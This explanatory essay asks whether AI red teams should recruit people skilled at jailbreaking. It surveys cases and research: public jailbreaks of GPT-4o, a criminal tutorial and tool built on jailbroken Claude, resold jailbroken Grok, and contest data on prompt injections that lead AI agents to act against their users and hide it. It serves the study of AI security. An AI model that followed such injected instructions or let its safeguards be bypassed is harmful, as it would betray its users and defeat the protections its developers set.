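# Should AI red teams recruit people skilled at breaking the systems they test?

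## What AI red teams do and who is skilled at breaking AI systems

An AI red team is a group of people who look for failures in an AI system by attacking it with the owner's permission, sometimes with the help of software. AI companies and government institutes run these teams to find dangerous failures before someone exploits them. The work takes a particular skill, which some people learned by breaking models without being asked. Red teams have to decide whether to recruit these people.

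One of the most prolific jailbreakers works under the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator, or Pliny the Prompter. OpenAI released GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and by 2:29 p.m. Pliny had posted an input on X that bypassed the model's restrictions. Pliny told VentureBeat soon afterwards that AI companies had sent a fair number of warnings but imposed no bans, and that they had also given some compliments and been "quite impressed". Pliny was also doing contract work, "including some red teaming", for unnamed clients. In *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), an episode of the Latent Space podcast, Pliny's collaborator John V recalled the two of them sharing research and "doing some contracts", and the pair presented BT6, a collective of 28 hackers.

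Pliny breaks commercial models in public, uninvited, and also tests systems for a fee. Pliny sees no conflict between the two and told VentureBeat that publishing jailbreaks is "a public service" that helps the companies do their job. An employer may be less comfortable with it, because a red team normally wants a private report and time to make repairs, and it gets neither if a working attack is posted on X the same day.

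### From target to report

The term "red team" comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of people who attack large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), notes that definitions of red teaming vary but agree on requiring a specific goal. "See whether the model is safe" is too vague to guide a tester, unlike "get the model to write working malware". In HackAPrompt, a public contest the paper discusses, entrants almost always had to make a model print one fixed phrase, over ten levels with different obstacles. That makes scoring easy, though Inie and colleagues wonder whether such an artificial goal changed how people attacked.

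The owner also decides what the testers may touch and for how long. After that, most of the work is trial and error. The tester sends an input, reads the response, changes something and tries again. Pliny, who nearly always works through public chat interfaces without seeing the systems behind them, told Latent Space that writing jailbreaks is "99% intuition". When a model stops refusing, someone has to judge whether the attack succeeded, because the answer may still be wrong or useless. The tester then repeats the attack, because a language model's output is partly random and an input that works once may fail the next time.

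The report to the owner gives the input, the version of the model, the output, how often the attack worked and how much harm it could do. The owner repairs the model or its filters, and the tester tries the attack again. This retest is easy to do badly, because a tester who checks only the exact input in the report won't find out whether a few more tries or a small change in wording would still work. Pliny boasted in 2024 that no company had ever fully patched one of these jailbreaks, and that a few retries or a couple of changed words would get any that seemed fixed working again.

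A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks work for a single request, but a universal jailbreak is one method that defeats a model's safeguards on most forbidden requests in a domain, such as biology or computer crime. Pliny specialises in these and calls them "skeleton keys". They matter more than ordinary jailbreaks because any number of people can use a method that one person has found.

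Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user attacks the model, a prompt injection targets the user. A third party hides instructions in material read by an AI agent, a model that acts on its user's behalf, for instance by browsing or handling mail. The instructions make the agent act against its user's wishes. OpenAI tests for this partly with software. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes an in-house automated red teamer that the company used to attack its own GPT-5.6. An automated red teamer is an AI model or program that writes and refines attacks without a person composing each one.

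The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of test scenarios in which the attack works at least once. People often confuse the two. Suppose testers try 50 scenarios 20 times each, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 15 scenarios. The success rate is 2% per attempt but 30% per scenario, because each scenario was tried repeatedly. If every attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at 2% an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of getting through. Real attempts are not independent. A skilled person learns from each failure, so the formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success, while a company that closes the account after ten tries reduces that chance.

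People outside red teams do some of this work through bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay for flaws that outsiders find and report privately. Hale (2026), in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, reported in November that OpenAI was raising its bounty rewards. Bounties often come with a safe harbour, a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test a system within stated rules.

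### Skill, history and conviction

People who argue about recruiting "hackers" or "jailbreakers" often use the word to refer at once to a person's skill, their unauthorized attacks, and any court ruling on those attacks. A skilled attacker has a record of getting past safeguards, with or without permission. A former attacker has attacked systems without permission, whether or not they were convicted. Many people fit only one of these definitions.

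A person can be skilled at breaking AI systems without ever having broken the rules. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular, a firm run by Dan Lahav, to test how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud. People who do this work spend their days attacking models with the owners' permission, and the job doesn't require them to have ever attacked one without permission.

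Rule-breaking does not need much skill either. Until OpenAI blocked Pliny's GPT-4o jailbreak, anyone could get past ChatGPT's safeguards without permission by pasting it in. Even people who write their own attacks may be beginners. Inie and colleagues summarise a user study by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people of varied backgrounds tried to jailbreak language models. Some people without computing training or expertise in the models succeeded, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often.

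Finally, a conviction may have nothing to do with computers. Someone convicted of tax evasion has a criminal record but, as far as anyone can tell from it, neither of the other two properties. Hacking convictions are more relevant, but less so than they appear. In 1988 a program by Robert Tappan Morris spread by itself through a flaw in Unix mail software and brought down the early internet. Morris had written it "simply to see if it could be done", a phrase Inie and colleagues quote. A jury convicted him in 1990. A recruiter could not tell from that verdict, which concerned mail software three decades before ChatGPT, whether he could jailbreak a chatbot.

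A candidate's history of unauthorised breaking is the hardest of these to establish, because companies have been vague about what they permit. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from the results, but also said it would warn or suspend users who kept sending prompts that violated its policies, and might ban them. The same experiments could fall under either statement. A year later, Pliny similarly said that some concern about legal trouble was wise, but that it was hard to know what to be concerned about while there were no clear laws on AI jailbreaking. A ban therefore shows that a company decided, by its own standards, that a user had gone too far. That is worth knowing about a candidate, but it is much weaker evidence than a court's finding, and a user with no sanctions on their account may simply have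 been careful.

### Who breaks models, and why

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 early jailbreakers in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each of them for further names. Eight interviewees had doctorates, two had no education beyond high school, and one had dropped out of community college. Their job titles included distinguished engineer, penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their computer systems), artist, and "inventory at a weed farm".

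Curiosity and fun drove most of these people, along with some concern about the harm that language models might do. Inie and colleagues call the whole activity red teaming, even though many of those who did it had no permission from the systems' owners. They also define it as "limit-seeking" and "non-malicious", but people who discuss their jailbreaks openly and agree to talk for an hour on video are unlikely to be the ones who sell them, so this method of finding interviewees could hardly have turned up much malice. One of the interviewees also helped to analyse the transcripts. The study is convincing about why hobbyists jailbroke models, but it cannot show what share of all jailbreakers were hobbyists.

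Formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time. A few prolific jailbreakers, working uninvited, kept public collections of what worked. Model developers used these collections too, because they had few people in-house who could do the same work.

Pliny fits the hobbyist type in some ways, having never jailbroken anything before language models came along, but has a more combative motive. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," Pliny told VentureBeat, and described each new jailbreak as a personal victory over the companies' researchers and resources. Pliny also regards guardrails as an obstacle to freedom of information and told Latent Space that they do little for real-world safety, because any seasoned attacker will quickly switch to another model. That opinion is awkward in someone a company might pay to strengthen its guardrails, though Pliny has also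 expressed a wish to see harmful flaws found and patched.

By 2026 a person with these skills could earn money from them in several ways. Contest specialists compete for prizes. In October, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its red-teaming contest with $300,000 in prize money for people who can jailbreak AI agents built on leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Bounty hunters, some of them full-time, sell individual flaws to the system's owner. Firms such as Irregular pay salaries. Users banned for misuse are a more mixed group, since they can include both persistent hobbyists and people who wanted the malware they asked for.

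Some people skilled at breaking AI systems sell to criminals. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes what researchers at the security company Cato Networks learned about Trim, a Russian-speaking forum user. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted a tutorial with six named methods for getting past the safeguards of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models. On 21 June, he offered the same audience a commercial product, an automated website vulnerability scanner that combined jailbroken Claude with a second AI model and 14 conventional scanning tools. It was free for the first 50 testers. Trim said he had paid $4 for access to Claude, using a key from a reseller on the messaging service Telegram.

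Trim also claimed that one of his methods worked in 90% of attempts, but he had something to sell and did not say how many attempts he had made. The tutorial does support one of Pliny's arguments, since it listed other models for readers to use when Claude refused. Mascellino calls Trim a cyber-criminal but reports no arrest or conviction, so a criminal record check might well find nothing if Trim applied for a red-team job under his legal name.

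His customers need less skill than he does, and Kriminal.ai's customers need almost none. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes this subscription chatbot, which promises criminals answers with "no filters, no guardrails". Researchers at ThreatDown, another security company, found in August 2026 that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The service appears in Google searches and publishes a price list with five tiers.

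### What a tester can reach

Insider risk is the chance that someone with trusted access misuses it, multiplied by the damage that would follow. Someone unlikely to cheat can therefore be the greater risk if they could do much more damage. In a hypothetical case, a tester with a 5% chance of cheating who could do $20,000 of harm represents an expected loss of $1,000. An employee with a 0.1% chance of cheating who could do $50 million of harm represents an expected loss of $50,000, despite being fifty times less likely to cheat. The damage depends mostly on the access level, meaning what the tester can reach.

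At the lowest level of access, the tester uses the public product. A dishonest tester can find a universal jailbreak and sell it, or report a weak version and keep the strong one. But Trim managed as much with a $4 key and no contract, so hiring the tester adds little danger. It mostly gives the tester permission to send forbidden requests, which excuses traffic that would get another user's account closed. The company's replies to each report also reveal which flaws it has yet to fix.

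The next level is a restricted or unreleased model, perhaps one with fewer safeguards than the version customers will get. A dishonest tester could use it for the crimes the safeguards exist to prevent, tell a competitor what it can do, or hold back a jailbreak to sell on launch day, when it would be worth the most. The company still controls the account, so it can log every request and cut the tester off. That limits the loss to whatever got out before somebody noticed.

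The highest level of access covers internal systems and staff knowledge, including reports of unrepaired flaws, the design of the filters and plans for the next round of tests. It may also include the company's own automated attack tools. Constantin writes that OpenAI's GPT-Red works too well to release, and an insider who copied such a tool could use it to attack models without any skill of their own. An insider can also do damage that is harder to spot, by recording a failed test as a pass or steering colleagues away from a weakness. Where security is poor, an insider might copy the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, and the company could not undo that by closing an account.

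Jobs do not always stay within one level. A contractor who spends weeks on an unreleased model talks to the staff who built it, hears what worries them, and picks up some of the knowledge from the level above.

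## Four answers to the question and the reasons given for them

People in computer security were debating this question long before people began jailbreaking chatbots. In Schwartau and Schmidt's *If the good guys don't hire the "unhireable," the bad guys will*, a debate in the trade magazine SC, former White House cybersecurity coordinator Howard Schmidt wrote that the argument went back more than 20 years and was "no closer to being settled". The debate continues, and Computer Weekly's *Would you hire a hacker?* (2025) reports that security experts think employers may be overlooking unconventional talent during a skills shortage.

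Most people who take a position give one of four answers. Some would recruit on skill and judge each person individually. Others would refuse anyone who has attacked systems without permission. A third group would compromise by paying skilled people through bounties and contests instead of hiring them. Some people who write about AI red teams think the teams already have enough skill at breaking models and are short of something else.

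### Recruit on skill and judge the person

In *Weighing the Risk of Hiring Hackers* (2010), the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether an employer should put someone convicted of a computer crime in a position of trust on its network. He said it depends on the crime, the ethics involved, how often that type of criminal reoffends, and, a great deal, on the individual. He would not let the fraudster Bernie Madoff manage an investment fund, but he could imagine a bank taking advice from a convicted bank robber.

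Schneier would consider hiring people convicted of computer crimes because hacking is "primarily a mindset", a way of thinking about security. He argued that computer systems are so complex that defending them often takes people who can think like attackers. He accepted that thinking like an attacker differs from acting like a criminal, but he thought that computer crime convictions varied hugely, that many of the early ones were unjust, and that a person may behave very differently as an adult than as a teenager. He would therefore count a conviction against a candidate, but not always reject them for it.

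Schneier likened "We don't hire hackers" to a rule of hiring only people with a particular certificate. He granted that employers who follow either rule make fewer bad hires, but said they also miss the best people. He also admitted that employers don't always have time to look closely at an individual. This is a large concession, because his position depends on someone judging each candidate well. Dan Geer, another security specialist, made the same assumption in 2000 when he told Martha Heller of CIO magazine that a "good judge of character" who was in charge risked little by hiring hackers. Neither man offered evidence that employers are good judges of character.

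It can be hard to judge whether a hacker has reformed, even when the facts are public. *Should You Hire a Hacker?*, which Dave Farber (2003) sent to his mailing list, forwards an article about a debate at the 2003 RSA security conference between the hacker Kevin Mitnick and his former prosecutor, Christopher Painter. Painter counted five convictions, four of them as an adult, and saw "very little remorse" in Mitnick. Mitnick, who by then ran a security firm, asked people to look at the previous three years, in which he thought he had proved himself. CRN's *Hiring Of Hackers Draws Heated Debate* reports that Jennifer Granick, a lawyer who had long defended hackers, said the question was whether someone can reform and called a blanket no "presumptuous".

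Other supporters care more about practical experience than about reform. In Khalaf and Krishnamurthy's *Should information security firms appoint former hackers to development roles?*, another SC debate, Simon Khalaf of Vernier Networks argued that an intruder has to make only one mistake to get caught, and that nobody is better at catching it than an ex-hacker. David Warburton of F5 Networks told Raconteur that security architects know best practice but often lack first-hand experience of how attackers chain several attacks together. Sam Curry, security chief at Cybereason, told the same publication that he spent years blocking the hiring of people with a criminal hacking past, but changed his mind, and apologised to those he had turned away, because some of his best colleagues used to be his adversaries. Curry's view is more credible because he once held the opposite one, but he based it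 on people who turned out well.

Winn Schwartau objected to treating trust as a yes-or-no decision based on Cold War criteria. In his SC piece, he listed people whom employers wrongly reject, including those without degrees, those in debt, those who smoke cannabis and those on the autism spectrum. In an earlier series, Schwartau (2015) added a friend who could not get a security clearance because of his brother's drug conviction. None of these reasons for rejection involves having attacked a computer. Schwartau makes a good case that screening rejects talented people for irrelevant reasons, but his argument gives less support to hiring former attackers, since employers have at least a relevant reason to reject them.

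Another argument, found in the title of his debate, is that criminals will hire whoever the defenders refuse. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Hiring Hackers*, the blog version of the 2010 essay, compared this to a prisoner's dilemma. One company may protect itself by turning felons away, but if every company does so, the felons go back to crime and all the companies lose.

The case for judging AI red teamers on skill starts with the lack of a good credential. Filtering on education would have excluded some of the active jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed. A recruiter can instead give candidates a model and see what they find. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) includes people with "expertise in adversarial testing" among the outsiders a company may use. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on defences against jailbreaks and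 prompt injections, calls human attackers "often the most effective adversaries". Both papers support recruiting skilled attackers, but neither shows that a red team needs people who learned by attacking systems without permission.

### Do not recruit people who attacked without permission

Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, wrote *What did you really expect?* (CERIAS, 2007) after police arrested a "reformed" hacker who had been working as a security consultant. Spafford thought the press should not have treated the arrest as a surprise. He gave three reasons for refusing to hire "reformed" hackers.

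He first argued that breaking into a system takes different skills from designing a secure one or auditing one, and that hackers may not be very skilled, since there are so many weak systems and ready-made tools. Ira Winkler, then chief security strategist at Hewlett-Packard, made the same argument against Mitnick at the RSA conference, saying that protecting a computer was the hard part. In *Hiring Hackers*, Seifried (2000) asked why these people got caught if they were so good, a jibe that opponents still repeat. He also pointed out that fixing every known hole in a network would not make it secure, because new problems keep appearing and somebody has to keep planning, checking and repairing.

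This argument works well against hiring people who break into systems to build secure ones, but a red team's job is mostly to break things. Spafford's remark about auditing applies better to red teams, because an auditor has to cover a system methodically and know what remains unchecked. Finding one striking flaw in a model doesn't tell its owner how many others there are.

Opponents also argue that people who have never made an unauthorised attack can think like attackers. According to IT Pro's *Would you employ a hacker or malware writer?*, security companies can teach this way of thinking to clever programmers with no such history. Chris Wysopal, a former member of the hacker group L0pht, partly disagreed in SC Media's *A Black and White Issue?* (2016). He said people can learn these skills in a lab, but some of the most skilled had practised on live networks "with or without permission".

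Spafford thought the risk mattered more than the skill. He argued that people who commit crimes have shown poor judgement or poor trustworthiness, and that although some reform, others reoffend, especially when an employer puts them near something valuable. He said that studies of criminals, especially fraudsters, had established this "time and again", but he named none. Seifried described the damage such a person could do as an administrator, who can read mail, reach every server and leave a hidden way back in with almost no trace.

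Spafford asked, "Why would a prudent manager take a risk when better alternatives are available?" His argument depends on those alternatives existing. Sathvik Krishnamurthy of Voltage Security, who argued against Khalaf in SC, claimed that someone with a doctorate from a top computer science programme would always be a better choice than a hacker and would also have high ethical standards, but he did not explain why a doctorate would make someone more ethical. Ian Glover, president of the British accreditation body Crest, told Raconteur that the shortage of skilled professionals was over, though the experts in Computer Weekly's 2025 feature evidently disagree.

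The alternatives also carry some risk. In 2002, Information Security News reported the analyst Steve Hunt's opinion that defenders and violators have the same fundamental skills but only defenders have a professional ethic. It also quoted William Knowles, who edited a security news list and suspected that companies opposed to hiring hackers were hiring them unknowingly. In a 2018 survey by the software company Malwarebytes, described by Raconteur, one in thirteen British security professionals admitted to "grey hat" activity, compared with one in twenty-two worldwide. Raconteur used the figures to warn against hiring ex-convicts, but they could as easily be used to warn against hiring people without convictions.

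Spafford's last reason was that hiring former criminals rewards them. Stories of hackers who become highly paid consultants may tempt others to take the same shortcut, and they are an insult to people who studied hard and followed the rules. Painter likewise worried at the RSA conference about what young people would learn from such stories. Marcus Ranum, who designed early internet security products, compared paying hackers to scattering breadcrumbs under the stove to get rid of cockroaches. A reader quoted the passage beneath Schneier's *Marcus Ranum's "The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security"* (2005).

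Ranum also came to doubt the hackers' motives, writing in *the network police blotter* in 2000 that he no longer believed malicious hackers who turned to legitimate work had realized they had been wrong. He thought most had simply noticed that they could earn a fortune, disclaim responsibility for the past and carry on doing much the same things. He proposed an eight-point code of ethics, under which an employer would hire a suspected or former cyber-criminal only when certain that the person followed the code. His own company went further and hired no former cyber-criminals.

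Ten years later, in his reply to Schneier, Ranum had moved closer to Schneier's position than their reputations would suggest. A reader of Schneier's blog quoted him as also answering "it depends", but leaning towards no because "it's harder to explain what happened if something goes wrong". This argument is about blame, since a manager would have to justify hiring a convicted hacker who then stole data, whereas theft by an ordinary employee would be put down to bad luck. Winkler asked what such a manager would tell shareholders, and Krishnamurthy warned that a large customer would find out about the hire during its checks on the supplier. These problems are real even if former attackers are no more dishonest than anyone else, but they don't help an employer judge which recruit would make the system safer.

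Schmidt objected to hiring former criminals for positions of trust, especially those requiring a security clearance, which a felony would normally rule out. He had never been inclined to hire them, but he conceded that some had skills useful for legitimate work such as finding vulnerabilities, and called the decision "certainly not a binary choice". He preferred to reach talented young people before they did anything serious. Phyllis Schneck of the US Department of Homeland Security took a firmer position, telling SC Media that her department wanted "integrity, not a criminal mindset".

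The part of the case most relevant to an AI company may be Spafford's aside that people who publish working attacks show "a disregard for the community" they endanger, whatever the law says. An employer has reason to worry that someone who posted a jailbreak on the day of a model's release might post the next one too. Hiring them would also teach ambitious newcomers that the quickest way to get a red-team contract is to embarrass the company in public. Ranum's worry about explanations would also apply if a jailbreak for an unreleased model leaked and the company had to admit that it had given access to someone it had once banned.

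But opponents of recruitment can't adopt Ranum's code unchanged, because its third point bans making tools "designed to evade or bypass security systems", which would forbid AI red teaming altogether. Davi Ottenheimer, commenting on Schneier's blog, offered a test that fits AI better, which is whether a person who thinks like an attacker respects the need for authorisation before acting like one.

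### Pay for the skill and keep its owners outside

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped create Microsoft's bounty programmes, told SC Media in 2016 that a bounty gives an organisation the benefit of hackers' experience "without having to hire hackers on". She recommended bounties to organisations that dislike risk or cannot employ felons. Moussouris had been policy chief at HackerOne, a bounty platform, when it ran "Hack the Pentagon", the US federal government's first bounty programme, from 18 April to 12 May 2016. In the same article, Schneck ruled out hiring people with criminal records at Homeland Security. That rule is compatible with running a federal bounty, because Schneck was talking about staff who work inside federal systems.

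A bounty separates finding a flaw from holding a trusted position. The organisation pays for a result it can check, so it has much less need to be the good judge of character Geer described, and the finder never gets what Winkler called "the keys to the kingdom". Wysopal described a similar separation for employees. He said organisations that hire hackers with a criminal past often use them as trainers or advisers and keep them away from securing or testing networks. One of Schneier's readers would have hired Mitnick "in a heartbeat" to teach employees about con artists' tricks, but would not have let him into the network. Winkler objected even to that limited role, and had blocked a proposal at Hewlett-Packard to pay Mitnick for a talk.

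Bounties answer some of Spafford's objections better than others. They reduce the risk of betrayal by an insider because bounty hunters don't become insiders. People who kept the rules can also compete on the same terms. But a former attacker who collects a large bounty has still profited from skills gained by breaking into things, and Ranum counted fees for penetration tests among the breadcrumbs. A supporter could answer that bounties give beginners a legal way to practise. Painter himself said that people could get experience of breaking into systems without breaking the law.

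An organisation has less control over testers who remain outside it. An outsider who finds a flaw can sell it elsewhere, publish it or keep it secret. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes duties for both sides. The system's owner should define what testers may do, give legal protection to those who test in good faith, and let them publish after a grace period. Testers should stay within the limits and report flaws through the agreed channel. According to the paper, neither side does this reliably in AI. Leading companies' usage policies often fail to protect good-faith researchers, and researchers often skip the normal steps for disclosure. In one example, researchers found a flaw that let people extract a model's training data. They told OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

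AI suits this approach in one way, since anyone can look for jailbreaks in a public chatbot, as Pliny does. A company can also put a target in a contest like Gray Swan's and pay whoever breaks it. But companies most want to find flaws before they release a model, when outsiders can attack it only if the company trusts them enough to give them access.

### Recruit other people, or machines

The writers who think red teams need something other than skilled attackers mostly don't discuss former attackers. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object to treating the work as a hunt for clever "gotcha" flags. They want red teams to ask what an organisation did, or failed to do, that could make its system fail in real conditions. Their process starts before anything is built, by asking whether the problem needs AI, and continues through seven stages to the system's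 retirement. A skilled jailbreaker could fill only one of the roles involved, that of a technical tester looking for flaws in the model. Policy experts would look for conflicts with regulation, ethicists for conflicts of values, and subject specialists for what might happen in use.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They ask whose interests the testing protects and who decides what counts as bad behaviour by a model. They found that ordinary people at the public events could test systems companies had already built but had no direct say in those under development. Recruiting better attackers would not give the public that say.

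Other writers propose recruiting particular groups. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's effects in the real world, points out that members of the public with no training in attacking systems can find failures that experts overlook, such as a system that works badly in some languages or cultures. Lutz and Weyl (2026), in *Red teaming with faith leaders*, would bring in religious leaders, partly because relying on mental health professionals to test for psychological harm may exclude some cultures. York University's *Fit for Deployment?* makes a similar case for lawyers. These proposals all rest on the observation that much harm occurs without an attacker. For example, a distressed person can get terrible advice from a chatbot without trying to break it, and a tester who concentrates on jailbreaks may never see that kind of conversation.

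A second group would rather automate the attacks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares people who attacked models by hand with the 3–5% of users who automated at least part of the work. Those who used automation succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Skill may explain part of that gap, because people able to automate an attack may have been better attackers to begin with. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, set AI models against one another in more than 600 pairings and found that attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. They forecast that human attackers, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, will lose their effectiveness as models improve. However, they represented the human attacker by a score on a test of academic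 knowledge, and it is far from obvious that doing well on such a test makes someone good at attacking models.

These two groups want nearly opposite things, although both would spend less on skilled attackers. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Suh (2025) argues that automation should make human red teamers more proficient, and warns that relying on it too heavily can take away the freedom of judgement that makes their expertise useful. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) organised a workshop on this tension between working at scale and keeping human expertise central, described in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*.

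Experimental evidence suggests that people still matter when software carries out the attacks. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 automated attacks using the same attacker with different instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both worked better than those in between. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the harms a red team covers are "a design decision rather than a discovery". If so, a company needs somebody who knows which harms are worth looking for, whether people or programs do the attacking.

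That is a good reason to hire subject experts, but it doesn't make skilled attackers redundant. A virologist can tell whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon, but may not know how to get the model to give one. A jailbreaker can get the answer but may not be able to tell whether it is dangerous. Which of them a team needs depends on its threat model, the assumptions it makes about who might cause harm and how. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the threat model the "core design feature" of an exercise. A company worried about determined criminals needs people who can imitate them, while one worried about what its chatbot tells lonely teenagers should probably start with psychologists.

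### How far the comparison with computer security holds

Sinha and colleagues think that AI red teaming should become a branch of the older security practice. They argue that real attackers go for the weakest part of a system, whether that is a model or ordinary software. They want AI teams to adopt the security profession's rules of engagement, a written agreement on the scope, limits and legal position of a test, made before it starts. For a recruit with a history of unauthorised attacks, such an agreement would improve on the vague policies under which many people learned to jailbreak, because it states what the tester may do and leaves no excuse for ignoring it.

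The comparison is weaker on past conduct. Schneier, Seifried and the speakers at the RSA conference were mostly arguing about people with criminal convictions. Many jailbreakers have broken a company's terms of service, but no one has enforced a law against them. Granick complained in 2003 that computer crime law was already too broad, because "unauthorized computer use" could cover anyone who pushed the limits. Breaking terms of service is even weaker evidence of a person's character than breaking such a law, especially when the terms are as unclear as OpenAI's were.

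A jailbreaker who carried on after several warnings has shown something about how they treat the rules of the company that may now employ them. The harm done matters too. Someone who gets a chatbot to produce forbidden text in their own account hasn't broken into anyone else's computer, whereas someone who uses prompt injection against strangers' AI agents may gain access to those strangers' email. Trim, the forum user who sold a hacking tool built on jailbroken Claude, is much more like the people Spafford had in mind, with or without a conviction.

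The old arguments about access also go too far when applied to AI red teams. Seifried feared a hacker with an administrator's password, and Schmidt had in mind jobs that need a security clearance, but finding a jailbreak requires neither. An AI company can therefore benefit from a skilled attacker's work while trusting them with almost nothing, which was harder for a company that wanted someone to secure its internal network. This weakens the case for a ban, but also the case for a job offer, since the company may be able to buy the same jailbreak through a bounty.

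Programmers can often fix an ordinary software vulnerability with a small change to the code. Sinha and colleagues write that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, and that researchers have made little progress in more than a decade on inputs that fool image classifiers. Ordinary computing has a few such cases too, including Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. On a security mailing list, Isaac Dawson (2005) quoted Ranum's argument that skill in a particular set of attacks becomes obsolete once everyone has installed the patch. That argument is weaker where no complete patch exists. But a dishonest recruit's knowledge would also stay useful, and a company could not make a leaked method worthless by issuing an update.

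Nobody can read a model the way an engineer reads source code, and when a model fails, its own developers often cannot say why. Krishnamurthy prefers to recruit computer scientists with a deep understanding of how things work, but that understanding is less of an advantage with AI models, and patient trial and error counts for more. On the other hand, security teams have traditionally looked for harm to the organisation that owns a system, such as lost money or stolen data, while AI models can also damage people's mental health or help someone to build a weapon. Sinha and colleagues advise teams that test for such harms to consult psychologists, sociologists, chemists or virologists, because a background in breaking into things does not provide that expertise.

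### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the quarrel comes down to five disputed questions, most of which evidence could help to answer.

1. How many flaws do skilled attackers find that other testers would miss? Khalaf thought ex-hackers had no equal, while Winkler called the idea that hackers have special skills "completely inaccurate". A fair comparison would set them against trained testers and subject experts with the same time and money, and would count how serious the flaws were as well as how many turned up.

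2. Can machines do the work instead? OpenAI already attacks its own models with GPT-Red. If Panfilov and colleagues are right about where this leads, a company that agonises over hiring jailbreakers is worrying about a temporary problem.

3. Are people who have attacked systems without permission more likely to betray an employer? Spafford was certain that they are and Curry came to trust them. The comparison has to be with the people a company would otherwise hire, some of whom also misbehave, and it has to separate criminals from those who only broke a chatbot's terms of service.

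4. How much of the danger can a company remove by limiting what a recruit can reach? Supporters of bounties assume that the answer is most of it. Moussouris herself warned that any contractor "could potentially pull a Snowden", a reference to the contractor who leaked US intelligence files in 2013.

5. What would be fair? A commenter called Tom told Schneier's readers that he had learned the job legally, at the cost of an expensive education, and that a company which hires a criminal takes work away from someone like him. Schneier had ended his essay with a sign that a Minneapolis lawyer described to him: "Snow shovelers wanted. Felons need not apply."

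## Whether skilled attackers find more flaws in AI models than other testers

The best evidence on how much testers differ comes from public contests, in which hundreds of people attack the same AI models for prizes. In one recent contest with 464 entrants, the 50 busiest made about 88% of the attempts, and the 50 most successful had about 88% of the successes. A contestant can come out ahead by trying more often, by succeeding more often per try, or by finding weaknesses that nobody else finds. A company can pay almost anyone to make more attempts, so the case for recruiting particular people rests on their success rate and the weaknesses only they find.

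### Who took part and what they broke

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes that contest, which Gray Swan ran over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote prompt injections for 41 scenarios in which an AI agent handled material such as email, code or web pages. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out a particular harmful action, and an AI judge checked whether its reply gave the user any hint of this. The contest website hid the models' names, so entrants could not choose targets by reputation.

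The entrants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which their makers have since replaced. Entrants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus in 13 of them. Criminals would probably succeed less often, because the entrants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly what the agent had to do.

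Gray Swan had held a much larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed in every scenario. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The paper's average of 12.7% is higher because Zou and colleagues divided by user sessions, not single attempts. They analysed the attacks and the models more than the people. Entrants averaged about 900 attempts and 31 successes each, which could mean that they all had similar results, or that a few dozen persistent people accounted for most of the attempts and successes while the rest soon stopped.

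The third contest, which HackerOne and the hacking-practice site Hack The Box ran for ten days in September 2025, gave everyone the same 11 tasks. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed the logs. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 were "active", meaning they solved at least one task. About 98% of active participants solved the first task and 34% solved the last. The first figure is high partly because the active group excludes everyone who solved nothing. Of all who registered, 42% solved the first task and 15% solved the last.

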